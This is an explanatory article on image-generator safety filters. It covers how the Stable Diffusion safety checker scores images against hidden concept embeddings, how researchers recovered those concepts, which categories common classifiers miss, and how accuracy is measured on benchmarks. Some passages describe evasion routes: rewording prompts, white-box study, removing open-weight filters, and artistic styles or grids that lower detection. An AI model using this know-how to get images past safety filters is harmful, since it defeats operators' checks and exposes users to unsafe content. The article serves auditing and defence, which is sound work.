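# How robust content filters for image generators are, and how they can be extended to new concepts

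## How output filters for image generators work

An image generator is a model that turns a written description, the prompt, into a picture. Most current generators start from random noise and remove it over several steps until a picture remains. They learn largely from images on the web, and people can ask them for anything, so they can produce pornography, gore, hateful imagery and realistic fakes of living people. Operators therefore add checks. An *output filter*, or post-hoc filter, checks the finished image before the user sees it and either lets it through or withholds it.

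Researchers' most common example is the *safety checker*, the output filter that came with the image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022. Stable Diffusion is an *open-weight* model, which means anyone can download its parameters and run it on their own machine. Hosted services such as ChatGPT keep the generator on the company's servers and send users only the picture.

### Where a check can sit

Developers can influence what an image generator produces before anyone uses it, by choosing its training images. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained the same generator on image collections that differed only in size and in the share of unsafe images, then gave each resulting model 10,000 prompts, nine in ten of them adversarial. When 1.2% of the training images were unsafe, 20.6% of the generated pictures were unsafe, compared with 16.6% when none of the training images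 were. They think the most likely explanation is that a generator can assemble an unsafe picture from parts it learned in harmless ones. Cleaning the training data therefore reduces the number of unsafe pictures that later checks have to catch, but many remain.

The prompt is checked next. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, a language model compares each request with the company's policy before the request reaches the generator, and a second model, which reads both text and images, then examines the prompt together with any picture the user uploaded. Refusing a request at this point saves the computation needed to generate an image. However, a prompt check has to predict what the image will show. That depends on the generator, but a filter that reads only the prompt returns the same verdict whichever generator is used. In *InGuard*, a study from Alibaba, Wang, Li and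 colleagues (2026) ran one set of sexual prompts through five open-weight generators and had a separate model label the results. That model flagged 30.5% of the images from one generator and 76.9% of those from another.

Many safeguards inside the generator change the result instead of checking it. *When Safety Collides* (2026) separates methods that edit the model's weights to remove a concept from methods that steer each generation away from harmful content. Wang and colleagues instead built a system that checks the image during generation. Roughly halfway through the steps, it estimates the finished image in the generator's compressed internal format and passes the estimate to a classifier that can abort the run. Aborting saves 50% to 55.6% of the steps. The classifier's F1, a score that combines missed images and false alarms, was only 0.26 to 1.71 percentage points below that of a classifier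 working on finished images. However, the operator needs access to the generator's internals and has to train a detector for each generator.

Only the check on the finished image examines what the user would receive. It can catch an unsafe image whether the prompt was innocent or was disguised and got past the text check. However, the operator must generate each image in full before checking it. The image also doesn't show what the user asked for, which can matter when the policy depends on intent. OpenAI trains its monitor to reason about the prompt's intent as well as the rules.

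### How a program compares a picture with a word

A program can compare a photograph with the word "weapon" by converting each into a list of numbers called an *embedding*. Images or texts with similar meanings have embeddings that lie close together. CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in 2021, places images and texts in one shared embedding space, so a photograph of a cat lands near the words "a photo of a cat".

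*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) describes how CLIP, which consists of an image network and a text network, was trained. The team collected 400 million images with accompanying text from the internet and trained both networks together on batches of 32,768 pairs. Each batch allows over a billion possible pairings of an image with a text, of which only 32,768 are real. Training raises the similarity of the real pairs and lowers that of all the others.

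The measure of likeness is *cosine similarity*, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings **a** and **b**:

$$\cos(\mathbf{a},\mathbf{b})=\frac{\mathbf{a}\cdot\mathbf{b}}{\lVert\mathbf{a}\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{b}\rVert}=\frac{\sum_i a_i b_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i b_i^2}}$$

It equals 1 when the two lists point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles, and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Their lengths do not affect the value.

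Real CLIP embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. In this example, a forbidden concept has the embedding (12, −5), whose length is 13. Image A has the embedding (3, 4), whose length is 5. Multiplying the two embeddings position by position and adding the results gives 3 × 12 + 4 × (−5) = 16. Dividing by the product of the lengths gives a score of 16 / (5 × 13), or about 0.25. Image B has the embedding (8, 15), whose length is 17, so its score is 21 / (17 × 13), or about 0.10. A filter that blocks images scoring above a *threshold* of 0.20 withholds A and shows B.

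Real thresholds for CLIP lie around 0.20, which is low and corresponds to an angle of about 78 degrees, not far from a right angle. *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (2026) explains that CLIP's image embeddings and text embeddings tend to occupy separate regions of the shared space. Matching pairs score higher than non-matching pairs, but *Closing the Modality Gap Aligns Group-Wise Semantics* (2026) finds that even matching pairs score far below 1.0. An image's score is therefore meaningful only in comparison with the scores other images get for the same concept, and an operator has to find a suitable threshold by testing on labelled images.

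CLIP is attractive for filtering because a new category needs no new training. Radford and colleagues classified pictures by embedding the category names and choosing the one closest to the picture's own embedding. On ImageNet, a standard test of object recognition, this method matched the accuracy of the original ResNet-50, an earlier network trained on 1.28 million labelled examples. In principle, then, someone can extend a filter by typing a word, but they would still need to measure whether it catches the right pictures.

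### Families of filter

The safety checker compares images with *concept embeddings*, the stored embeddings of forbidden concepts. Its makers had not documented it, so Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022), in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, worked out the procedure from the code. CLIP's image network turns the finished image into 768 numbers. The program then computes the cosine similarity between those numbers and the text embeddings of 17 concepts, all sexual. Each concept has its own threshold, between 0.18 and 0.22, and the program blacks out the image if any score exceeds its threshold. If the image is close to any of three additional "special care" embeddings, the program slightly lowers the thresholds for the 17 concepts. It does not weigh one concept against another, and it considers the picture's setting only as far as the 768 numbers reflect it.

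A *trained classifier* is a network trained on images that people have labeled safe or unsafe, until its output score separates the two groups. Wang and colleagues list several in wide use. The LAION classifier is a light model on top of CLIP, built to clean very large training sets. Q16 learned what counts as inappropriate from data on socio-moral values. NudeNet includes a detector that locates and names body parts in a picture, so the operator can decide which names trigger a block. A person can then check the reason for each decision, but a list of body parts does not cover gore. These tools were trained on different labels, and Wang and colleagues warn that anyone who needs coverage of gore or copyrighted characters must test for it or adapt the tool. A classifier trained on photographs may also need adapting before it works well on generated images.

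A *vision-language model* takes an image and a text instruction and outputs text. When it is used as a filter, the instruction contains the *policy*, the written rules that say which images to block, and the output is a verdict, often with a category. LlavaGuard, for instance, sorts unsafe images into nine categories, including hate, nudity, animal cruelty and disasters. OpenAI's monitor is also this type of filter. An operator can change what such a filter should block by rewriting the instruction, with no retraining, although the model may not follow the new text faithfully. These filters also need much more computing power than image classifiers. The LlavaGuard version that Friedrich and colleagues used has seven billion parameters, while the image classifier that Wang and colleagues used has about 89 million.

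These tools disagree on what is unsafe. Friedrich and colleagues scored the same generated pictures with LlavaGuard, two other vision-language filters (LlamaGuard-3 Vision and ShieldGemma 2) and the safety checker. For the generator trained without unsafe images, the filters flagged between 9.2% and 19.3% of pictures. All four gave that generator a lower rate than the generators trained with 1.2% and 5% unsafe images, so they were detecting something in common, but they differed in strictness and in the categories they covered. Any accuracy figure for a filter is therefore relative to the policy used to label the images.

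### Counting the errors

Evaluators measure a filter by labeling a set of images under a policy and comparing the labels with the filter's results. For example, if 100 of 10,000 images are unsafe, a filter that catches 90% of the unsafe images and wrongly blocks 5% of the safe ones will block 90 unsafe images and 495 safe ones.

| | Blocked | Shown | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 90 | 10 | 100 |
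| Safe | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

The usual measures all come from these counts.

| Measure | Definition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | share of all images that are unsafe before filtering | 100 / 10,000 = 1% |
| Recall | share of unsafe images that the filter blocks | 90 / 100 = 90% |
| False positive rate | share of safe images that the filter blocks | 495 / 9,900 = 5% |
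| Precision | share of blocked images that are in fact unsafe | 90 / 585 ≈ 15% |
| F1 | harmonic mean of precision and recall | 180 / 685 ≈ 26% |

The precision tends to surprise people. This filter is right about 95% of safe images and 90% of unsafe ones, and yet more than five in six of the pictures it blocks are harmless. The cause is the base rate. There are 99 safe images for every unsafe one, and 5% of a very large group outnumbers 90% of a very small one. With base rate *b*, recall *r* and false positive rate *f*:

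$$\text{precision}=\frac{r\,b}{r\,b+f\,(1-b)}$$

The same filter would have a precision of 67% if 10% of the images were unsafe, 95% if half were, and less than 2% if only 0.1% were. To reach a precision of 50% at the original base rate of 1%, with recall unchanged, the operator would have to cut the false positive rate to about 0.9%. Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, does not reveal this problem. At the 1% base rate, the example filter has an accuracy of about 95%, which is lower than the 99% of a filter that never blocks anything.

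A base rate of unsafe images near 1% is a fair guess for ordinary use. When Friedrich and colleagues gave seven models safe prompts, LlavaGuard flagged 0.5% to 1.5% of the images. They attributed these flags to classifier noise, so the true rate may well be lower. On adversarial prompts, LlavaGuard flagged 18% to 29%. A filter's precision will therefore be far higher on a test set full of provocative prompts than in everyday traffic.

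All of these measures except the base rate depend on the threshold. A higher threshold blocks fewer safe images but misses more unsafe ones. *AUC*, which does not depend on a threshold, is the probability that a random unsafe image scores higher than a random safe one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The example contains 990,000 pairs of an unsafe and a safe image, and an AUC of 0.97 would mean that the safe image scores higher in about 29,700 of them. The base rate does not affect AUC, so when unsafe images are rare, most of the images a filter blocks can be harmless even if its AUC is excellent.

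Published figures sometimes need converting to fit these definitions. For one of its two ChatGPT Images 2.5 models, OpenAI reports results on prompts designed to break its rules. The model gave a safe image in 77.0% of cases, OpenAI's checks blocked 21.9%, and an unsafe image would have got through in 1.09%. These are shares of all cases, so recall has to be calculated by dividing the blocked cases by the blocked and missed cases together. It is roughly 95% overall, about 99% for sexual content and 78% for the category that covers violent and nonviolent wrongdoing. These figures describe the whole chain of checks, not the output filter alone, and a test made up of rule-breaking prompts cannot give a false positive rate for ordinary ones.

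### Who is using the generator

How useful these numbers are depends on what the user wants and can do. For an ordinary user who isn't thinking about the filter, the important measures are how often it blocks harmless requests and how often an unsafe image appears unrequested. Averages can hide odd failures on particular prompts. When Rando and colleagues asked Stable Diffusion for Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, the safety checker blocked 8 of 15 non-explicit results. It blocked none when they replaced Trump with Joe Biden or Penélope Cruz.

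A user who sees only a hosted filter's decisions has *black-box* access to it. To evade the filter, the user can reword a request and try again, but each attempt reveals little, and the operator can log the attempts. OpenAI suspends some accounts when it detects a continuing pattern of misuse. Recall on ordinary images is a poor measure of how well a filter resists evasion, because a user trying to evade it is looking for the images it gets wrong. Researchers therefore also report *robust accuracy*, the share of correctly classified images that a filter still classifies correctly after they are deliberately altered.

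With *white-box* access, the user can also inspect the filter's parameters and study its mistakes as often as they like without the operator noticing. A user can have this access even when the generator runs on a company's servers, if the company uses a filter that anyone can download. Keeping the concepts secret did little to protect the safety checker, because Rando and colleagues recovered nearly all of them from the published numbers.

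Anyone who runs the whole system can remove the output filter, because it is a step in their own software. Friedrich and colleagues make this point about open-weight releases in general and consider changes made during training more durable. If a company offers an open-weight generator through its own website, the company controls the filter, and its customers are in the same position as the users of any other hosted service.

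## Finding out what a filter checks for

An operator needs to know which kinds of image a filter checks for before relying on it. Reading the safety checker's code was enough to learn how it works, but it took an audit to find out which kinds of image it covers.

### How the safety checker reaches a verdict

The procedure is in a short file, the *safety checker*, in Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for running image generators. The file contains only placeholders for 17 concept embeddings, three special care embeddings, and their thresholds. The actual values come with the checker's downloaded parameters. Bumblebee, a library that reimplements such models in the programming language Elixir, has a more compact version of the same calculation, and the constants below follow that version.

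The program first compares the image with the three special care concepts. Call the image's embedding **v**, the special care embeddings **d**₁ to **d**₃ and their thresholds *u*₁ to *u*₃. The program then sets an adjustment, *a*:

$$a=\begin{cases}0.01 & \text{if } \cos(\mathbf{v},\mathbf{d}_j)>u_j \text{ for at least one } j\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Next it gives the image one score for each of the 17 forbidden concepts, whose embeddings are **c**₁ to **c**₁₇ and whose thresholds are *t*₁ to *t*₁₇:

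$$s_i=\cos(\mathbf{v},\mathbf{c}_i)-t_i+a$$

If any of the 17 scores is above zero, the program blocks the image. Adding 0.01 to every score has the same effect as lowering every threshold by 0.01. (The pseudocode that Rando and colleagues printed has the two values of *a* the wrong way round, although their description in words agrees with the code. Anyone rebuilding the checker should follow the code.)

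The two tables below use a harmless picture of a family at the beach as an example. The thresholds are real, given to two decimal places, but the similarities are invented.

| Special care concept | Threshold | Similarity | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| young girl | 0.20 | 0.187 | −0.013 |
| young child | 0.22 | 0.226 | +0.006 |
| little girl | 0.19 | 0.181 | −0.009 |

One difference is positive, so the adjustment is 0.01. The program then scores the picture against the forbidden concepts. The table gives the four highest scores.

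| Forbidden concept | Threshold | Similarity | Score without adjustment | Score with adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nude | 0.19 | 0.184 | −0.006 | **+0.004** |
| naked | 0.19 | 0.177 | −0.013 | −0.003 |
| sexual | 0.18 | 0.162 | −0.018 | −0.008 |
| explicit content | 0.19 | 0.151 | −0.039 | −0.029 |

The score for "nude" is now above zero, so the program blocks the picture. The same beach scene would have passed without a child in it.

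The special care stage never blocks an image by itself. It changes the verdict only when the image's highest unadjusted score lies between −0.01 and 0, so a picture of a child that is far from all 17 concepts still passes. The filter blocks any image that exceeds even one threshold slightly. It doesn't add scores together, so an image that falls just short of all 17 thresholds passes.

Operators can adjust the filter with a single value in the code, which starts at zero. According to a code comment that Boykis (2022) reproduced in a blog post about the filter, a higher value makes the filter stronger but blocks more benign images. Starting at 0.01 would treat every image as strictly as the beach picture. However, the value moves all 17 thresholds together, and no setting makes the filter check for a new kind of content. Boykis took the hand-set thresholds as a sign that content safety still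 depends heavily on human judgment.

### What the 2022 audit found

The code contains only the concepts' embeddings, not their names, so Rando and colleagues recovered the names by guessing. They ran a large vocabulary, including common English words, names of body parts and published lists of offensive terms, through the same CLIP text network that the filter's makers had used. If a guess had a cosine similarity of 1 with a stored embedding, it was the concept. When no single word matched, they tried short phrases, using the closest words as hints. Testing the whole vocabulary took about a minute on a graphics card that anyone can rent for less than a dollar.

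They identified 15 of the 17 forbidden concepts exactly. Their best guesses for the other two, "naked person" and "nipples", had similarities of 0.93 and 0.95 with the stored embeddings. After the paper's release, someone pointed them to a plain list of the concepts in a repository belonging to LAION, which assembles large image datasets. The list confirmed the 15 matches and showed that the other two were "naked child" and "visible nipples". A similarity of 0.93 was therefore not enough to tell "person" from "child", an important difference when judging this filter. An auditor using this method should treat only exact matches as settled.

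The 17 forbidden concepts all concern nudity or sex, and none covers violence, gore or other disturbing content. When the team generated violent pictures, the checker blocked none of them, even those of children. The three special care concepts all describe children, but they only make the checker more sensitive to the 17 forbidden concepts. The checker also did not block realistic pictures of real people in invented situations, which OpenAI's DALL·E prohibited at the time.

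These omissions come from the checker's limited scope. It had no concept that stood for violence, so a better version of CLIP or a lower threshold would not have helped. The checker also missed some of the sexual content it was built to catch, particularly in crowded scenes, but testing and tuning can reduce this second kind of fault. An operator who finds an unsafe picture among a filter's approved images needs to know which of the two faults let it through.

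In the audit, the team also found false positives, such as the swimming-pool pictures of Donald Trump. When they tried the same scene with "a man" and "a woman", the checker blocked none of the pictures. They traced the blocked pictures of Trump to the concept "nsfw", short for "not safe for work", a warning label people use online. Every blocked example they printed exceeded the threshold for "nsfw", and some also exceeded the thresholds for "uncensored" and "18+". They conclude that CLIP places pictures of Trump near "nsfw" for reasons unrelated to what the pictures show.

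One plausible reason is the choice of words. "Nude" names something visible in a picture, whereas "nsfw", "uncensored" and "18+" are labels that people attach to web pages. CLIP learned from images and the text around them, so its embedding of such a label may reflect whatever tends to appear beside it. Rando and colleagues did not test this explanation. They also call their search for false positives non-exhaustive, and with 8 pictures blocked out of only 15, the true share for that prompt could be anywhere from about 27% to 79%. The contrast with the other people is more informative than the exact figure, though the paper does not say how many pictures were made of each.

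Some false positives had no person in them. The paper reproduces two abstract images, first shared by a Twitter user, that the checker matched to a special care concept and to "nude". An operator who saw only that the images were blocked could not have guessed why. Printing the name of the matched concept beside each blocked image makes such errors much easier to diagnose, and the same team published a tool that does this.

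### The dispute over secrecy

The developers told Rando and colleagues that they had hidden the words to minimise users' exposure to explicit content. The list does consist largely of crude terms, and the researchers accept that the concern was valid, but they still think hiding the list did more harm than good.

Their main argument is that documentation helps people who build products on the generator. A developer who knows that a filter ignores gore can add a second check. Without documentation, the same developer may assume that a "safety checker" deals with gore and discover the gap from a user's complaint. Their second argument is that hidden concepts can be used for censorship. Anyone could add an embedding for a political symbol to such a list, and users would see only that some images came back black. Their last argument is an old principle of computer security, that a system's protection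 should not depend on keeping its design secret.

However, the developers were concerned about explicit words, and the criticism is mostly about coverage, so one sentence could have largely addressed both: "This filter looks for nudity and sexual content, applies stricter limits when a child appears, and does not check for violence." Nothing in that sentence is something users need to be shielded from. The developers could have put the full list in a separate file behind a warning. Secrecy is easier to defend for a hosted filter, because outsiders never receive the embeddings and cannot search for matching words. Even then, publishing the categories reveals little that outsiders couldn't learn from a few test images.

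Some of the silence may have been due more to haste than to policy. Rando and colleagues report that the first, limited release of Stable Diffusion had no safety checker, and that developers added one three days before the public release. The LAION list was already online, but it did not mention Stable Diffusion or explain how anyone used the concepts, and it contained five special care concepts, while the checker has three. When a user asked Stable Diffusion's developers what the concepts were, they did not refer the user to this list. Rando and colleagues recommend that future releases include documented safeguards, a maintained list of known failures and a named contact for reporting new ones.

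### What the common classifiers cover

Guessing words works only when a filter's concepts began as words. Q16, the classifier built on moral judgments, also compares an image with stored text embeddings. Its developers started with the embeddings of two ordinary sentences, one for morally positive images and one for morally negative ones, then adjusted them until they separated a set of labelled images. The adjusted embeddings may not match any phrase, so an auditor has to look at the training data to learn what such a filter covers.

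In *UnsafeBench*, Qu, Shen and colleagues (2024) read the documentation and examined the training data of several widely used filters to judge which categories of unsafe image each was meant to detect. They used 11 categories from OpenAI's 2022 content policy for DALL·E. The table follows their assignments.

| Filter | What it learned from | Categories in scope |
|---|---|---|
| Q16 | 2,941 real-world images rated morally positive or negative | hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, shocking content, illegal activity, deception, politics, health |
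| MultiHeaded | 800 labelled AI-generated images | sexual content, violence, shocking content, hate, politics |
| LAION detector | a subset of the web dataset LAION-400M | sexual content, harassment |
| NudeNet | about 160,000 automatically labelled images | sexual content |
| Safety checker | no training of its own beyond CLIP; 17 chosen concepts | sexual content |

Q16 has the broadest scope of the five but doesn't cover nudity or sex, so an operator who used it alone would leave pornography unchecked. For this reason, researchers often run it together with NudeNet. The pair covers every category on Qu and colleagues' list except spam.

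A filter's scope can also be too broad. The concepts behind Q16's training images include inequality and degradation, so it could classify a news photograph of poverty as morally negative, although few operators would want to block one. Political images are in scope for both Q16 and MultiHeaded because OpenAI's policy at the time restricted them. MultiHeaded has a separate output for each of its five categories, so an operator who allows political cartoons can ignore the political output. Q16 has only one output, so the operator can't tell whether it flagged a cartoon for its politics or for blood in the picture.

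The assignments are judgments. Qu and colleagues had to decide what "morally negative" means in terms of a content policy, and another team might have decided differently. They list harassment within the LAION detector's scope but say it mainly detects sexual images and nudity, so it would be unwise to rely on it for harassment without testing.

UnsafeBench assumes that GPT-4V, OpenAI's vision-language model, covers all 11 categories because OpenAI wrote the policy that defines them. It extends this assumption to two open vision-language models, LLaVA and InstructBLIP, because their developers trained them on instructions that GPT-4V had generated. Yet LLaVA's F1 on spam images was only about 0.05, which shows that a filter can nominally cover a category and still detect almost nothing in it. An operator can write any category into a vision-language model's instruction, so the model's declared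 scope reveals less about what it can detect than the scope of a classifier with fixed outputs does.

### Filters that come with current open-weight models

Makers of open-weight generators now describe their safeguards in more detail than Stable Diffusion's developers did in 2022. The fullest account comes from the German company Black Forest Labs, in its model card for *FLUX.2-dev*, a 32-billion-parameter generator released in November 2025. The model's repository includes filters that check both inputs and outputs for content the company calls "NSFW" or "IP-infringing". The second term presumably refers to content such as copyrighted characters and brands. The non-commercial licence requires anyone using the model to run filters or review images manually.

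Black Forest Labs filters more on its own servers. Its *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026) lists the types of content that its hosted services have filters for. Comparing that list with the model card shows how the two differ.

| Content | Filters supplied with FLUX.2 [dev] | Filters on the hosted services |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | yes, as "NSFW" | yes |
| Intellectual property | yes | not listed |
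| Violence and gore | not listed | yes |
| Hate | not listed | yes |
| Self-harm | not listed | yes |

Someone who tries FLUX.2 through the company's website and then installs the open weights may therefore lose the check for gore, which was also the main gap in the safety checker. The card doesn't define "NSFW", which might include some violence, and it mentions gore only in describing the filters for the company's paying developers, who can adjust the gore filter to suit their product. The hosted service checks for sexual images of children and intimate images of real people made without their consent, using the company's own filters and others from outside suppliers, including Hive and Microsoft.

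The card also doesn't explain how the supplied filters work or how often they err. It reports outside testing with about 2,800 prompts before release, but those tests measured whether the generator itself would produce sexual images of children or non-consensual intimate images. Black Forest Labs had trained the model not to produce either. Good results on those tests therefore don't show that the output filter recognises ordinary pornography or a copyrighted character.

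The smaller FLUX.2 [klein] models come with similar filters. Black Forest Labs' model card *FLUX.2 klein base 4B* describes them as covering NSFW and "protected content" in both inputs and outputs. The licence requirement is narrower here, since filters or manual review are compulsory only for the nine-billion-parameter versions, according to Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2 klein 4b fp8*. The company released the four-billion-parameter versions under Apache 2.0, a general software licence that has no rule about filters.

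Another company can also serve the same weights with its own filter. The terms in NVIDIA's *FLUX.2-klein-4B*, a page for trying the model on NVIDIA's servers, refer to NVIDIA's Cosmos guardrail. Submitting images there tests NVIDIA's safeguards, and the results may not apply to the filter in Black Forest Labs' repository. The FLUX.2 descriptions may also not apply to newer models. Black Forest Labs lists FLUX 3 Image Klein, with 5.6 billion parameters, as its current open-weight image generator, and anyone adopting it needs to check what comes with that release.

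Ideogram 4.0, released in 2026, ranked first among open-weight models on the DesignArena leaderboard, according to The Decoder's *Ideogram 4.0 drops as an open-weight model with native 2K resolution*. Ideogram's *Safety* describes safeguards in the training data, in the model's behaviour and in filtering at runtime. The developers of ComfyUI, a program for running generators on one's own computer, say that the filter is inside the model's weights and that they cannot adjust it. On that description, it isn't an output filter in the usual sense, because ComfyUI runs no separate check on the finished picture. An auditor also has less to examine than with the safety checker. There is no list of concepts to decode and no threshold to read, so the only way to learn what the filter covers is to try prompts and look at the results.

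Users have already done some of this informally, and they complain mainly of false positives. The volunteers behind mflux-community's *ideogram-4-mflux-q8*, a version of the model for another program, warn that the filter often blocks innocuous plain-text requests. They connect this with the model's training, which used only captions in a structured format. One Hugging Face user opened a discussion titled *the pormpt "Photo of woman lying om grass" gets blocked*. These anecdotes do not give a rate, but they suggest that the verdict depends partly on how a request is formatted. The mflux volunteers add that a blocked request returns a flat grey image with no error message. An evaluator who runs thousands of prompts automatically could easily mistake these images for safe pictures that the filter allowed, and so record false positives as correct decisions.

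News coverage is a poor guide to whether a model comes with a filter or what that filter checks for. Tom's Hardware's *Alibaba claims new Qwen Image 2.1 AI model beats Google Nano Banana* describes another prominent open-weight generator of 2026 by its small size, benchmark scores and new restriction on commercial resale. An operator can't determine from these details whether the download includes a filter. It is safest to assume that the model's images are unchecked until its card or repository shows that a filter is included.

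## Measuring accuracy on ordinary images

To find out how often a filter is right about the categories it covers, an operator has to test it on labelled images. The score depends heavily on which images are used and who labels them.

### Building a test set

The best test images come from the generator that the filter will check. Qu and colleagues compared web images with AI-generated ones for UnsafeBench and found that the generated images were noisier and more complex, and that their CLIP embeddings fell in different regions. A filter that does well on photographs can therefore do worse on generated images.

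Annotators should label the picture and ignore the prompt, because generators often fail to draw what a prompt describes. In *When Understanding Becomes a Risk*, Leng, Chu and colleagues (2026) gave seven generators 50 crude and convoluted prompts from the forum 4chan. Of the pictures from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, 80.0% were damaged, usually showing garbled pixels or just the text of the prompt. When the team replaced the offensive words with harmless ones, 75.5% were still damaged. An evaluator who labelled damaged pictures unsafe because of their prompts would mark a filter wrong for letting meaningless pixels through.

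Annotators also need a written policy. Bao, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *VMODA* that the rules on acceptable images vary between platforms and regions. For UnsafeBench, three of the researchers labelled the images themselves, partly because crowd workers might not recognise hate symbols. They first read OpenAI's definition of each category. Two of them then independently marked each image as safe, unsafe or not applicable (too blurry or garbled to judge). When they disagreed, the third also labelled the image, and the majority label was used.

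The share of images on which annotators agree can mislead, because two people who mark nearly everything safe will often agree by chance. *Kappa* corrects for this. If *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ the agreement expected by chance, then:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

A kappa of 1 means full agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Cohen's kappa is for two annotators, and Fleiss's also handles more. Leng and colleagues' annotators agreed on whether pictures were damaged in 89.6% of cases, and on the perceived gender of the people in them in 95.6%. The gender task had less than half as many disagreements, but its kappa was only slightly higher, 0.776 against 0.719, because chance alone would have produced more agreement on gender (about 80%, calculated from the kappa formula) than on damage (about 63%).

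UnsafeBench reports a Fleiss' kappa of only 0.47, which it describes as moderate agreement among annotators. The annotators had three labels, so some of their disagreements may have been about whether a picture was usable. Even so, the low kappa limits what the benchmark can show, because a filter's "error" on a disputed image may match the view of the annotator who was outvoted.

Published test sets also contain mistakes. Bao and colleagues reported inconsistent or disputable labels in five popular ones, and the maintainers of two had confirmed the corrections by the time the paper appeared. The team used its own filter to find suspect labels, then had people check them. Correcting a test set this way can overstate that filter's accuracy, because nobody rechecks images where the filter agrees with a wrong label.

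Some of the safe images, such as medical diagrams, statues and people in swimwear, should resemble unsafe ones. UnsafeBench has many of these because the team searched for pictures using 158 unsafe keywords, and more than half of the usable results were harmless. Such images are much rarer in everyday traffic, so an operator also needs a random sample of ordinary output.

### Accuracy by category

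UnsafeBench began with 5,815 images from the web dataset LAION-5B and 7,117 from Lexica, a gallery of AI-generated images made mostly with Stable Diffusion. Removing the images marked not applicable left 10,146, of which 40% were unsafe. The table gives F1 for the sexual category. The last row gives the F1 of a filter that blocks every image, calculated from the published counts of safe and unsafe images.

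| Filter | Web images | Generated images |
|---|---|---|
| Safety checker | 0.833 | 0.727 |
| LAION detector | 0.783 | 0.678 |
| NudeNet | 0.650 | 0.596 |
| MultiHeaded | 0.692 | 0.815 |
| LLaVA | 0.674 | 0.866 |
| InstructBLIP | 0.796 | 0.757 |
| GPT-4V | 0.866 | 0.827 |
| Blocking every image | 0.817 | 0.757 |

The safety checker, the LAION detector and NudeNet all scored lower on generated images than on web images. MultiHeaded, which was trained on generated images, scored higher on them. Qu and colleagues attribute such differences largely to the mismatch between training and test images. However, 69% of the web images in this category were unsafe, compared with 61% of the generated ones. F1 falls when the share of unsafe images falls, even if recall and false positive rate stay the same, so the safety checker's F1 drop of 0.106 overstates how much worse it is at judging generated images.

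The last row also shows that an F1 near 0.8 can mean little. On generated images, the safety checker scored below a filter that blocks everything. The checker is still far more useful, because it lets users see some of their pictures, but F1 does not count safe images that a filter correctly shows.

For hateful images, the best F1 was only 0.533, from Q16. Qu and colleagues conclude that filters handle hateful content much less well than sexual content. Part of that gap comes from the mix of images. Only 16% of the pictures in the hate category were unsafe, so a filter that blocked every picture in the category would score 0.28. Q16 beat that baseline by a wider margin than any filter beat the equivalent baseline for sexual images. LLaVA and InstructBLIP scored below 0.28 on hateful images.

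The error rates for hate are more useful than the F1 scores. Q16 missed 30.6% of hateful images and blocked 16.6% of safe ones. GPT-4V missed 14.4% but blocked 42.5% of safe ones, which brought its F1 down to 0.423. An operator worried mainly about missed hate symbols might still prefer GPT-4V, although both filters missed some neo-Nazi tattoos and an antisemitic meme.

GPT-4V had the highest F1 across all 11 categories, at 0.709. It scored 0.61 when told only to judge whether the image was safe, and 0.68 or 0.71 when also given a definition of unsafe content. Checking 1,000 images with GPT-4V cost about $20 and took 50 minutes. The cheaper combination of Q16 and NudeNet scored 0.665 on the categories they cover between them.

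### Artistic style and grids

Qu and colleagues clustered the misclassified images and noticed that filters often missed generated images that showed unsafe scenes in an artistic style or combined several small pictures, commonly four or nine, in a grid.

To test this, the team chose 40 realistic images, 20 sexual and 20 violent, that the relevant filters had classified correctly. They used Stable Diffusion to restyle each one as an oil painting at six strengths, and also arranged each in 2×2, 3×3 and 4×4 grids. After they discarded cases where the restyling had changed the content, 17 originals and 153 variations remained. NudeNet, the LAION detector and Q16 generally made more mistakes as the style grew stronger and the grids larger.

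This follow-up is too small to show how large the effect is. Even if one filter was tested on all 17 originals, a single picture would move its score by about six percentage points. The team also started from images that the filters had got right, so accuracy could only fall, but that doesn't easily explain why it kept falling as the changes grew stronger. For grids, a plausible reason is that the safety checker shrinks every image to 224 × 224 pixels, which leaves at most 56 × 56 for each picture in a four-by-four grid. An operator whose product returns grids can check each picture before joining them together.

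### Newer evaluations

Leng and colleagues needed a filter to label 82,880 generated images, so they first compared three candidates with human judgment. Two annotators labelled a random sample of 400 images as safe or unsafe (Cohen's kappa 0.786) and settled their disagreements by discussion. The safety checker agreed with the final labels on 59.0% of images, the Unsafe Diffusion classifier (which UnsafeBench calls MultiHeaded) on 73.5%, and the Moderation API, a commercial service, on 89.2%.

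With 400 images, the margin of error is about five percentage points on the lowest figure and three on the highest, so the ranking is reliable. The safety checker's 59.0% is harder to interpret, because the prompts asked for violent, disturbing, hateful and political pictures as well as sexual ones, and the checker detects only sexual content. Agreement also counts misses and false alarms together, so recall and precision can't be determined from it.

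The same team then ran each generator's output through an NSFW detector and used the Moderation API to look for unsafe images that the detector missed. On 30 prompts covering all five kinds of content, the unsafe share of images from a generator called Bagel fell from 47.3% to 26.7%. If the Moderation API classified the images correctly, the detector caught about 44% of the unsafe ones.

More capable models also miss some explicit content. According to *Red-Teaming NSFW Image Classifiers as Text-to-Image Safeguards*, classifiers including GPT-4o and Gemini misjudged between 4.1% and 36% of the nude and sexual pictures in a large generated set.

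Filters do much worse when the harm lies in how people could use a picture. *FVH-Bench* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested them on 500 generated images that human reviewers had confirmed as harmful, such as fabricated records and a cartoon poster with unsafe medication advice. It also tested them on 200 harmless ones in the same visual formats.

| Filter | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
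| LlavaGuard v1.2 | 1.6% | 0.0% |
| ShieldGemma 2 | 5.6% | 5.5% |
| Llama Guard 4, image only | 14.6% | 0.0% |
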